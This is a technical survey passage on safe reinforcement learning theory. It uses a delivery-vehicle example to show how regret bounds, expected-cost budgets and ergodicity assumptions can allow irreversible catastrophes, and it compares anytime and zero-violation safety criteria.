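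The operator can't easily check such a guarantee against past experience. As Plaut and colleagues note, people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. If the daily risk were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 days without a catastrophe would be 5%. An operator reassured by that record would still face a 95% chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 days.

### Spending a budget on catastrophe

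An agent can satisfy its safety constraint in every episode and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the operator assigns a cost of 1 to losing the vehicle and 0 to everything else, then sets a budget of 0.01 per episode. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of losing the vehicle, so a policy with a 1% risk meets the budget exactly. An agent that always follows such policies has no cumulative violation, signed or hard, and also meets the zero-violation requirement, which applies to every policy used during learning. Its chance of surviving 1,000 episodes without a reset is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

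The delivery agent's original budget is even more permissive. Crossing the lake costs 10 and the daily budget is 4, so the agent may begin each day by crossing with probability 0.4, as long as it otherwise takes the slow route. Its expected cost is then 4, so its violation is zero, yet the vehicle has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten days. This agent would earn little, but if a dangerous action were profitable, the best policy within the budget would usually take it as often as the budget allowed.

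*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) states the general result that the best policies under a limit on expected cost, or on the probability of exceeding the budget, can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount. The paper gives the example of a car, which needs fuel at every point of its route, so having enough in expectation is not sufficient.

The operator could set a smaller budget, but it would have to shrink as the number of episodes grew. For 99% survival, the budget has to be about 0.00001 per episode over 1,000 episodes, and a thousand times smaller over a million. Keeping the budget at 4 and raising the cost of a sunk vehicle from 10 to 400,000 would have the same effect as setting the budget to 0.00001. Either way, the agent has to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from a slightly larger one. At that risk it would average one loss per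 100,000 episodes, and without a reset the first loss would end the run.

A budget of zero allows no risk, but if costs are never negative, no policy can stay strictly below that budget, so Slater's condition fails. The guarantees for FlexDOME, CV-OPS and many other algorithms then don't apply. OptCMDP's guarantee doesn't need the condition, and with a zero budget its hard violation is the total risk. If this total were equal to the square root of the number of episodes, the agent would lose about 32 vehicles in 1,000 episodes. That growth is sublinear, but the agent needs a reset after every loss to continue.

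### Low regret despite a catastrophe

Regret measures lost reward, so it is less directly connected with catastrophe than total risk is. Regret can stay low despite catastrophes, most often because the environment resets. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, measures regret over repeated episodes, each starting from a reset. In the delivery example, sinking a vehicle with the first parcel adds 7.6 to regret, no more than a day spent in the depot. If the agent did this on 100 days out of 10,000 and otherwise drove perfectly, its regret would be 100 × 7.6 = 760, only 1% of what the best safe policy earns.

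The agent can also have low regret because the catastrophe comes late. Suppose it has one vehicle, each step is worth at most 1, and the vehicle enters a trap 1,000 steps before the end of a million-step run. The trap adds at most 1,000 to the agent's regret, which is the square root of a million. The agent could enter the trap about √T steps before the end of every run of T steps and still have sublinear regret. A dangerous experiment near the end of the planned run adds little regret because little reward remains to be lost, even though the operator may still want to use the vehicle the next day.

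A third possibility is that the definition of regret evaluates the agent only from the states it has actually reached. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, study a single uninterrupted run in which a reward i steps ahead counts γ^i times its full value, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. They define regret as

Regret(T) = [V*(s_1) − V_1(s_1)] + … + [V*(s_T) − V_T(s_T)]

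Here s_t is the agent's own state at step t, V*(s_t) is the discounted reward the best policy would earn from that state, and V_t(s_t) is the discounted reward the agent can expect to earn from it. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) calls this kind of regret a standard metric.

Suppose the delivery agent has no cost budget and γ is 0.99. The best policy takes the fast route every time and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent sinks with the first parcel, its value is 0 and the first term of the regret is 100. Every later term is zero, because the best policy would also earn nothing if it started from the same sunken state. After a million parcels, the regret is still 100, although the agent has missed a million units of reward.

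He et al. acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, so a regret guarantee does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They consider this a fundamental limitation of learning without restarts in such a setting.

Eight years earlier, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had described the same problem in repeated games where the opponent reacts to the learner's past choices. In their example, the opponent reacts only to the learner's first action. If that action is y, the learner has a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise its loss is always zero. Standard regret measures how much the learner could have reduced its loss by choosing differently in each round while the opponent still reacted to the original choices. Here, that amount is zero. They proposed policy regret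 instead, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played another sequence from the start. If the learner chooses y with probability p, its policy regret over T rounds is at least pT.

They also show how an algorithm could exploit the standard definition of regret. If some action always provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad in the next round, the algorithm can repeat that action forever and keep its regret constant, only because the alternatives look just as bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

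Asymptotic optimality has a similar weakness. Its strong form requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the most it could still earn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately enters a "hell" state that it can't leave, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that an agent can meet the definition even if it destroys itself on the first step. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, warn that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

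Plaut and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss in their definition of regret for an agent with a mentor. Action-based regret compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. Suppose the mentor always takes the slow route, which earns 0.6, and the agent sinks with the first of a million parcels. The action-based regret is 0.6, for that one parcel, while the state-based regret is 0.6 for each of the other 999,999, or almost 600,000 in total.

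Regret doesn't count a pedestrian's death unless the reward includes it. Suppose each trip through the pedestrian street has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone. An agent that follows the best policy makes four such trips a day and has zero regret, but its chance of causing a death within 1,000 days is about 4%. Including deaths in the reward doesn't necessarily change this. The fast route earns 0.4 more than the slow one, so without a separate cost budget it remains the better choice unless the penalty for a death exceeds 40,000. With a penalty of 1,000, the best policy would make all ten trips through the street.

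An agent can keep taking such risks even if it has almost no regret. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, and picks the worse option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret is 20 after a million steps and grows logarithmically, but it never stops making mistakes. If each mistake also carried a 5% chance of a fatal accident not reflected in the reward, the agent would have a 36% chance of getting through the million steps without one. That chance would fall toward zero as the run continued.

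### When low regret rules out a trap

Sublinear regret can exclude a trap, but only if the agent has a single life, the reward in the trap is low, and regret is measured against the total that the best policy would earn from the start of the run. Leike and colleagues define regret relative to this total.

Suppose the agent enters a trap by step s with probability q, and from then on earns at least Δ less per step than the best policy. Apart from a fixed amount that does not depend on T, its expected regret after T steps is at least

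q × Δ × (T − s)

For example, if q is 0.1% and Δ is 1, the regret from the trap is about 1,000 after a million steps and about a million after a billion steps, while the square root of a billion is only about 31,600. Any positive q makes the regret grow linearly, so it eventually exceeds any sublinear bound. If a single agent, with settings that don't depend on the planned length, has sublinear regret at every horizon, q must be zero for every s, so the agent has no chance of ever entering the trap.

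For a single horizon, the bound limits the chance of an early catastrophe. If expected regret over a million steps is at most 1,000, and a trapped agent loses 1 per step, then the chance that it enters the trap in the first half of the run is at most 1,000/500,000, or 0.2%. The bound puts almost no limit on the chance that it enters the trap in the last 1,000 steps. If the agent uses different settings for each planned run length, sublinear regret makes the chance of entering the trap early go to zero as runs get longer, but the agent may still enter it late.

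This sensitivity to survival makes low regret much harder to achieve. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a learner that starts with a small reserve and must stop as soon as its losses use it up. One of their examples is a medical trial, where an ethics committee decides beforehand how much harm should end the experiment. For sensible policies in long runs, they estimate that

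expected reward ≈ probability of survival × expected reward without the risk of ruin

If the average reward is 0.2 per round, lowering the probability of survival by one percentage point reduces the expected total reward by about 2,000 over a million rounds and by about 20,000 over ten million. The learner can't make up this loss later, because it plays no more rounds once it is ruined. The early rounds are the most dangerous, so the learner has to favour options that already look good before it has explored much. Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy the learner uses, there is some version of the problem in which another policy beats it by an amount proportional to T.

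Complete caution doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that never tried to cross the lake would also have linear regret if the ice were solid and the crossing were the most profitable route. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in both cases without further assumptions. Leike and colleagues obtain sublinear regret by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

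## The recoverability assumptions inside the proofs

Most regret proofs for a single uninterrupted run assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Researchers often call such an environment ergodic, but they also use the word for a different property, and an agent's situation can have one property without the other.

### Two meanings of ergodicity

In regret proofs, ergodicity usually means that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows, so it never loses access to any part of the world. In the term's other sense, a stream of rewards is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average a single agent earns over an endless run.

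Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, consider a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states, where each reward depends only on the present move. They show that if the agent keeps returning to every state and does not go round in a fixed cycle, its average reward over one long run matches the long-run average across many runs. The converse is false. If every action earns 0.5 everywhere, the two averages agree even in an environment full of traps.

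Long-run agreement between the average across a fleet and the average over time for one vehicle also offers little protection. Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles always takes the lake route, and the ice breaks on 1% of crossings. Each vehicle eventually sinks, so its average reward over an endless run is zero. The fleet average differs on the first trip, when 99% of the vehicles still arrive, but it falls close to zero after enough trips because nearly every vehicle has sunk. The two averages agree in the limit, but by then the operator has lost the whole fleet.

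### Classes of environment

Theorists classify environments by which states an agent can reach from which others. The table follows the definitions in *REGAL* by Bartlett and Tewari (2012) and adds multichain as the general case.

| Class | Condition | Example with a delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other | The states are "dry" and "wet", and the weather changes at random whatever the vehicle does |
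| Unichain | Every policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, and may leave other states for good | The states are "depot" and "garage". The agent need never visit the garage, but a vehicle there always returns to the depot |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | There are two depots, and the agent can stay at either or drive to the other |
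| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy | There are two depots and a "brand-new" state, which ends with the first trip |
| Multichain | The states may form groups with no way back from one to another, and the best average reward may differ between groups | The states are "working" and "sunk" |

Every ergodic environment is both unichain and communicating, and the first four classes all fall within the weakly communicating one. Bartlett and Tewari stop at that class because an agent in a general environment might start in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, likewise call weakly communicating environments the largest class in which one can hope for a guarantee covering every case.

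A weakly communicating environment can contain a trap only if no policy can avoid it. If every route, including the slow one, carries some risk of wrecking the vehicle, every policy eventually leaves the state "working" for good and ends in "wrecked". The best long-run average reward is then zero. An agent that wrecks its vehicle on the first trip therefore has no positive regret, and it satisfies the same upper bounds as an agent that keeps the vehicle going for ten years.

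### How the diameter enters a regret bound

Jaksch and colleagues introduced UCRL2, and its analysis shows where a proof needs recoverability. UCRL2 uses the same kind of optimism as OptCMDP, but without resets or a cost budget. It replans whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles.

Its regret bound depends on the diameter, D. For any two states, take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest such average over all pairs of states. An environment is communicating exactly when D is finite.

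With rewards between 0 and 1, the diameter D limits how much better it can be to start in one state than in another. An agent that starts in a distant village can drive to the depot in at most D steps on average and then do what it would have done if it had started there. It misses at most D units of reward on average, so starting at the depot can't be worth more than D extra.

The proof then uses this limit to price the agent's errors. Suppose the agent overestimates by 0.01 the probability that an action leads to the depot, and underestimates the probability that it leads to the village by the same amount. If D is 50, this error makes the action look better by at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Such errors shrink as the agent gathers data. After adding them up over the run, Jaksch and colleagues find that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

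Regret(T) ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. If the environment contains a trap, the step about driving back to the depot fails. No policy leads out of the lake, D is infinite, and a single wrong estimate can cost the agent all its future reward.

A near-trap makes the bound useless for any practical run, even though D is finite. Suppose a salvage crew gives the sunken delivery vehicle a one-in-a-million chance of returning to the depot at each step, so D is a million. The agent can't lose more than 1 per step, so regret can't exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. With two states, three actions and δ set to 5%, that takes about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 19 billion years at one step per second. Lowering the bound on average regret to 0.01 per step would take a run about 12,000 times longer. If the chance of escape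 were one in ten, D would be 10 and the bound would fall below T after about 28 million steps.

Much of that number comes from how general the proof is, since a single sinking loses only about a million units of reward on average. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound that grows with √D instead of D for a version of the algorithm with tighter confidence intervals. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound becomes informative after 12 million steps in this example, instead of 12 trillion.

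Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. For any algorithm, Jaksch and colleagues construct an environment in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of a million, this lower bound is 1.5 million after 100 million steps. They also allow the environment to change a fixed number of times during the run, but the diameter must stay below D throughout, so a bridge can't collapse and permanently cut off part of the map.

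### Infinite diameters without a trap

An infinite diameter does not always mean that the agent is in danger. Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states, one slightly worse than the other. Suppose the worse state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the better one gives 1, and the right action in the worse state has a 1% chance of moving the agent to the better one. The diameter is infinite because the agent can never return to the worse state, but it has no reason to return. An agent that starts in the worse state loses only 0.1 per step for an average of 100 steps, or 10 in total on average.

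That total, called the span of the bias, is the difference in value between the best and worst starting states when the agent acts optimally from then on. Bartlett and Tewari prove a regret bound that replaces the diameter with the span, which is never larger. But the version of their algorithm with this better bound requires an upper limit on the span in advance. For a safety engineer, this amounts to knowing, before the agent has made any mistakes, how much reward it could lose from the worst one.

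They also proposed a version that needs no such limit, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) reports a major flaw in its proof. That paper's algorithm, TUCRL, deals with infinite diameters that arise because the designer has listed states that can't occur, which is common in practice. In the standard "mountain car" task, for example, the listed positions and speeds include a car at the far left edge moving quickly to the right. The car could only have gained that speed by starting beyond the edge. An optimistic agent keeps trying to reach such states, so its regret grows linearly.

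TUCRL treats a transition to an unseen state as impossible once it has tried the action more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t. With 20 states and five actions, the threshold is 100 attempts after a million steps. The threshold rises with time, so the algorithm later reconsiders transitions it has ruled out.

Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as the first algorithm to learn efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, and they extend their results to multichain environments. The extension assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. It therefore allows for unreachable states but not for traps, which the agent can't leave once it enters. The delivery agent's lake violates the assumption because the agent can reach it from the depot but can't return.

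### Safety constraints without resets

The same quantities appear when the agent has a cost budget and runs without resets. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) measures regret against the best average reward within the budget and violation as a signed sum.

For ergodic environments, they obtain regret that grows like √T and a violation bounded by a constant, apart from logarithms. The constant depends on the mixing time and the hitting time. The mixing time is the longest any policy can take, from any starting state, to come close to its long-run distribution over states. The hitting time depends on how rarely a policy can visit a state in the long run, and is 100 if the rarest state under any policy accounts for one step in a hundred. With a mixing time of 10, a hitting time of 100, 20 states and five actions, the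 two largest terms of the violation bound add up to about 6 trillion. This omits constants and logarithms, as well as division by the square of the safety margin, which would make the total larger.

The algorithm relies on ergodicity to gather data. It follows one policy for a long stretch, waits for the effect of the starting state to fade, and estimates the value of each state from the agent's visits to it. In the example above, a single stretch would last about 6.4 million steps in a run planned for one million. A trap would defeat the method because the agent would never return to the states outside it.

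Ergodicity also removes the reason for caution. If every policy keeps visiting every state, no policy can avoid the dangerous ones, and the agent always gets out of them again. The assumption makes exploration automatic, but it excludes problems where an agent could avoid a catastrophe by staying away from dangerous states.

In weakly communicating environments, Chen and colleagues divide the run into stretches and plan each one separately, as if it were an episode. The environment doesn't reset between stretches, so each one starts where the last ended. To account for bad starting states, the proof adds at most one span per stretch to the bound. A trap would make the span infinite. Their efficient algorithm has regret and violation of order T^(2/3). A second algorithm achieves √T for both, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Both algorithms need the spans for reward and cost as inputs.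 Chen and colleagues also report that earlier results for these settings appear to be wrong because the proofs did not properly bound the span.

Aggarwal and colleagues present algorithms with √T regret and "zero constraint violation" in ergodic environments. Their violation total is also signed, so policies that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset policies that violate it. The result therefore does not mean that every policy used during learning is safe.

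In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee, in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), published the first efficient algorithm with √T regret and violation for weakly communicating environments. Earlier methods adjusted a multiplier during the run, which kept changing the rewards the agent was planning for. Yu and colleagues instead add the running total of violations, z, to the agent's state and give it the reward

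reward for the action + Φ(z before) − Φ(z after)

The function Φ is zero when z is negative, rises slowly at first as z becomes positive, and then rises linearly. An action that increases a positive z receives a penalty, and one that decreases it receives a bonus. The slope of Φ is bounded, so no single penalty can be very large. Over the whole run, the penalties and bonuses cancel except for Φ at the final total, so an agent that goes 3 over its budget and later 3 under it recovers the entire penalty.

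The theorem assumes that a best safe policy exists whose average reward and cost are the same from every starting state. The agent must be given the rewards, the costs, the Slater margin and the spans, so only the transitions are unknown. In the delivery example, it would be told that a crossing costs 10 but not that the vehicle would stay at the bottom of the lake. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps, the new algorithm's regret and violation both grew sublinearly. The efficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues earned more reward than the best safe policy, but its violation grew linearly. The new algorithm is faster and needs less computation, but its guarantee still applies only where there is no trap that the agent could avoid.

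### A robot that earns more per trip

Baumann and colleagues use a delivery robot to show how an average over many runs can mislead. The robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes a crowd, and on 1% of trips someone in the crowd wrecks the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80.

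The figure of 89.1 is calculated as if a working robot were available at the start of every trip. A robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, so its expected lifetime total is 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can continue indefinitely.

Expected reward would be a good enough guide here if the agent used the right horizon. The direct route's expected total after n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n), which is below the safe route's 80n from the 23rd trip onwards. An agent that knows the 1% risk and maximises its expected total over 1,000 trips will avoid the crowd almost until the end. The agent goes wrong if it judges each trip separately, which would be fine if it were reset after each one.

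### A bet that grows on average

The coin toss in the same tutorial is more troubling, because a longer horizon doesn't help. A player starts with 100 and stakes some fraction of it on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. If the player stakes everything, the expected amount grows by 5% per round.

Suppose a player starts with 100 dollars, and each round multiplies the money by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. After two rounds the player has 225, 90, 90 or 36 dollars, with equal probability. The average is 110.25 dollars, but only one of the four outcomes is above 100. One head and one tail multiply the money by 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds the expected amount is about 13,150 dollars because a tiny number of players win enormous sums, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players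 are ahead at that point, and only about one in 7,000 after 1,000 rounds.

This game and the robot example both have a good average over many runs and a bad outcome in almost every run, but only the robot's environment contains a trap, because the robot loses everything in one event. No single toss in the game is fatal, and a long enough streak of heads would restore any loss.

Agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also lost money on the coin toss, although less than a player who always stakes everything. Baumann and colleagues explain that switching to the average reward per step would not solve the problem, because that method still takes the expected value first and would choose the largest stake.

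### Ergodicity transformations

An ergodicity transformation rescales the accumulated reward so that its step-by-step changes have the same average over many runs as along one run. For the coin toss, the right transformation is the logarithm. If the player stakes a fraction α, the logarithm of the money changes on average by

½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α)

per round. At α = 1 this is about −0.053, which is the typical player's loss. It is highest at α = 0.25, where the typical player gains about 0.6% per round and has nearly 50,000 after 1,000 rounds. By maximising the expected change in the logarithm, an agent learns to stake a quarter of its money.

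When the agent doesn't know the rules of the game, it can estimate a reward transformation from data. In one method the tutorial describes, the agent records a series of accumulated rewards, measures how the size of the next change depends on the total so far, and fits a function that evens out these changes. It then trains on the transformed rewards. This way, PPO learned to win the coin toss and did better on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm to a target. Another method makes the agent face the same choice several times within one training episode, so it experiences how losses compound.

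Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, use an agent that maximises a weighted mix of expected reward and an estimate of its long-run growth rate. The agent computes this estimate from the rewards in a sliding window, without fitting a transformation. Their analysis assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which excludes traps.

These methods correct how an agent weighs losses it already knows about. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that maximises expected logarithmic wealth will refuse any bet with a known chance of total ruin. But before its first crossing of the lake, the delivery agent's history is the same whether the ice is thick or thin, so any transformation it estimates from that history is the same too. A player can learn the rules of the coin toss by losing 40% a few times and playing on, but the delivery agent would lose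 the vehicle the first time a crossing showed that the ice was thin.

The practical approximations may also lose the infinite penalty. Sheng and Baumann take a root of the total reward in the window and keep its sign, which lets them handle negative totals. A sunken vehicle that earns zero reward throughout the window then scores zero, which is worse than a good delivery route but no worse than an hour of waiting at the depot.

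### When recovery is a reasonable assumption

Resets make the assumption true by construction. Fruit and colleagues note that a task in which the environment keeps returning to its starting states, such as a video game, satisfies their condition. The assumption can also hold in continuing systems. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a wireless sensor that must send as many packets as possible within a limit on average power. Its queue grows if it waits too long, but it can clear the queue when the channel improves. Keeping the water in a tank near a target level is similar, provided the tank can't burst and the agent can always add or drain water.

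Baumann and colleagues explain that the agent only needs to be able to leave any bad state and reach the states where the best policy operates, so not every state has to be reachable under every policy. The time this takes also matters, because a near-trap satisfies the condition even though escaping it may take longer than the whole run. Operators of a deployed agent need to know whether it can repair its worst possible mistake within the period they care about.

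Deleting the only copy of a file, injuring a person and sinking a vehicle all fail this test. Engineers can't verify the assumption in advance from an agent's log, because a run without a catastrophe may have missed the dangerous action. They can sometimes make the assumption true by keeping backups or fencing off the lake. The regret bound then applies to the environment inside the fence, and its proof depends on the fence being in the right place. Some researchers instead have the agent find the boundary, allowing it to enter a new state only if it has good evidence that it can come back.

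## Criteria that must hold at every moment

An agent that may enter a new state only if it can probably come back must pass a test before each step. Later good behaviour can't make up for a failed test, as it could if only the total were limited. Researchers have proposed several such criteria, and some allow more risk than their names suggest.

### Three meanings of "anytime"

In regret theory, an anytime bound holds at every run length. The agent's settings don't depend on the planned length, so the operator can stop the run after 100 days or 10,000 and the bound still holds. But it may only limit a total, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe on the first day.

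McMahan and Zhu use "anytime constraint" to mean that the actual total cost so far must stay within the budget at every step, with probability one.

The third meaning concerns the policies an agent goes through while it learns. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm anytime if it returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it, meaning a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. Their algorithm runs its current policy for a number of episodes, estimates the cost and how it would change with the policy's parameters, and makes a small change that should keep the cost within the limit. If it uses enough episodes, each update to a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least the probability the operator chose.

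That probability applies to a single update. At 99% per update, the chance that 100 updates in a row are all safe may be only 37%. Raising the per-update probability to 99.999% brings that chance to 99.9%. This takes at most two and a half times as many episodes per update, because the number of episodes in the error bounds grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks. A follow-up, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), also calculates how many episodes the algorithm needs to return to safety from an unsafe policy.

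An agent can satisfy the third meaning but not the second. For example, the delivery agent that chooses the street with probability 0.4 counts as safe every day under the third meaning, although it often overspends.

### Zero violation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

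expected cost of the policy in episode k ≤ b, for every k from 1 to K

where b is the budget. The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so it doesn't build up from one update to the next. Other researchers use the term more loosely. In the work of Liu, Li and Yang, "zero violation" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end.

An agent with no information can't meet this requirement, because its first policy might have an expected cost above the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the budget. For example, the delivery agent might know that always taking the slow route has an expected cost of 0.

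The OptPess-LP algorithm keeps the same kind of records as OptCMDP. It is optimistic about rewards, which leads it to explore, and pessimistic about costs. It adds an allowance to each cost estimate, larger where it has less data, and permits only policies that stay within the budget even with these inflated costs. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, every policy it permits is safe.

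At first the allowances are so large that even the known safe policy fails this test, so the agent repeats that policy, and each repetition shrinks the allowances. It starts to explore once the safe policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, because similar policies then pass the test too.

The wait can be very long. Without the lake, the delivery agent has one state, two actions and ten steps a day, and the midpoint is 2. For a δ of 5% and a planned run of 100,000 days, the algorithm's formulas keep it on the slow route for about 61,000 days, or 168 years. Most of this wait comes from an allowance for unknown transitions, which is unnecessary when there is only one state. Without it, the wait would be about 500 days.

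Even then, the agent controls only its expected cost. Zuo and Stradi analyse an algorithm, S-OPS, that makes this easy to see. If a new policy has a pessimistic cost w above the budget, and the known policy costs c, the agent chooses the known policy for the episode with probability

(w − b) / (w − c)

and the new one otherwise. A policy of ten street trips has a w of 10, so the probability is (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6. On four mornings out of ten, the agent sets out to follow the new policy all day, although it doesn't know that policy to be safe. The day counts as safe because the expected cost, 0.4 × 10 = 4, includes the random choice.

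The same reasoning lets an agent try the lake. Pessimism about cost limits how often it may take an unknown action but doesn't forbid it. If the inflated cost of a crossing is 100 and the day's other trips leave 2 units of the budget, the agent may cross with probability 2%, and its optimism about the reward encourages it to do so. The true cost of a crossing is 10, so this adds only 0.2 to the expected cost, and the day counts as safe even if the vehicle sinks.

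Liu and colleagues consider an agent that knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how much of the budget it uses, but not which policy it is. For this agent, they guarantee only that signed violation stays below a constant. Their second algorithm is a primal-dual method with a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Because the margin doesn't depend on the planned number of episodes, the bound is anytime in the first sense. During the first episodes, however, the margin may be too large for any policy to satisfy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this phase lasts 1,250 days for the delivery agent without the lake, and the agent may exceed its budget on every one of those days.

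*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar opening phase, in which policies may be unsafe, and guarantees with high probability that every later policy is safe. The total violation therefore does not depend on the run length. This is little help when a mistake is irreversible, since the agent may make it in the opening phase.

Prior knowledge is just as necessary when the limit applies to each step. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, report that earlier algorithms could avoid violations because they were given a safe action for every state, or a set of safe transitions. Without such knowledge, some violation is unavoidable. Their algorithm explores aggressively at the start to find the dangerous actions sooner and violate the limit less often afterwards.

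### A budget that the agent never exceeds

McMahan and Zhu's criterion limits what the agent actually spends. If c_t is the cost at step t, B the budget and H the number of steps, it requires that

P(c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1

With a daily budget of 4, the delivery agent can make at most four street trips a day, and it can't cross the lake because one crossing uses 10. It can still make four street trips and six slow ones every day and earn 7.6, as much as the best policy earns under an expected budget.

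The words "for every k" matter only if some costs are negative. Otherwise the running total never falls, so checking it at the end is enough. McMahan and Zhu represent refuelling as a negative cost. A car that burns 50 litres and then adds 20 has used a net 30, but with a 40-litre tank it would run out before refuelling.

An ordinary policy, which looks only at the present state, can do very badly under such a constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step example, restated here in terms of tolls. A vehicle has 4 in its toll account. It must first pass a gate that charges 4 on half of all days and nothing on the others. It can then go home or take a toll road that costs 4 and earns a reward of 10.

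| Policy at the toll road | Average reward | Most it can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only if the gate was free | 5 | 4 |
| Never take it | 0 | 4 |
| Take it on half of all days, at random | 5 | 8 |

A policy that doesn't remember the first charge can meet the anytime constraint only by never taking the toll road. The random policy satisfies an expected budget of 4, but it spends 8 on a quarter of all days. Preventing this by lowering the expected budget requires a budget of 2, and then the agent never takes the toll road either. Remembering the first charge solves the problem without reducing reward.

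The agent needs to remember only the total it has spent, not each payment. McMahan and Zhu therefore build a new set of states, each of which combines an ordinary state with a running total:

1. The vehicle starts at "gate, 0 spent".
2. The gate charges 0 or 4, so the next state is either "toll road ahead, 0 spent" or "toll road ahead, 4 spent".
3. In each new state, the agent may take an action only if every cost the action could have would keep the total within the budget. With 0 spent it may take the toll road or go home, and with 4 spent it may only go home.

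This produces an ordinary unconstrained MDP, which standard methods can solve. The permitted actions may sometimes lead to a state where no action fits within the remaining budget, so the solver must avoid paths to such states. These dead ends don't occur if an action that uses none of the budget, such as waiting, is always available.

The difficulty is the number of possible running totals. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, a budget of 100 allows at most 101 totals. If costs have many decimal places, almost every combination of actions may have a different total, and 30 steps with two possible actions at each step can produce over a billion totals.

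No known method avoids this problem in general. In the knapsack problem, a hiker wants the most valuable set of items whose total weight the bag can hold. McMahan and Zhu turn this into an anytime-constrained problem with a single state. At step i the agent either leaves item i or takes it, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. A method that always found the best policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

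The constraint leaves no chance of failure if the agent's information about costs is correct, but the agent has to know every cost that each action could have. It can find these costs by trial and error, and McMahan and Zhu give bounds on how much experience that takes, but they leave open how to avoid violations while learning. Requiring the constraint to hold with probability one can also be too strict. If even the slow route has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a cost above 4, the delivery agent can't deliver anything.

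### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, accept that some risk nearly always remains and let the operator choose how much. They compare their agent to a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift out of it.

The agent starts from a home state and explores with an outbound policy. At a random time the operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

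P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ p

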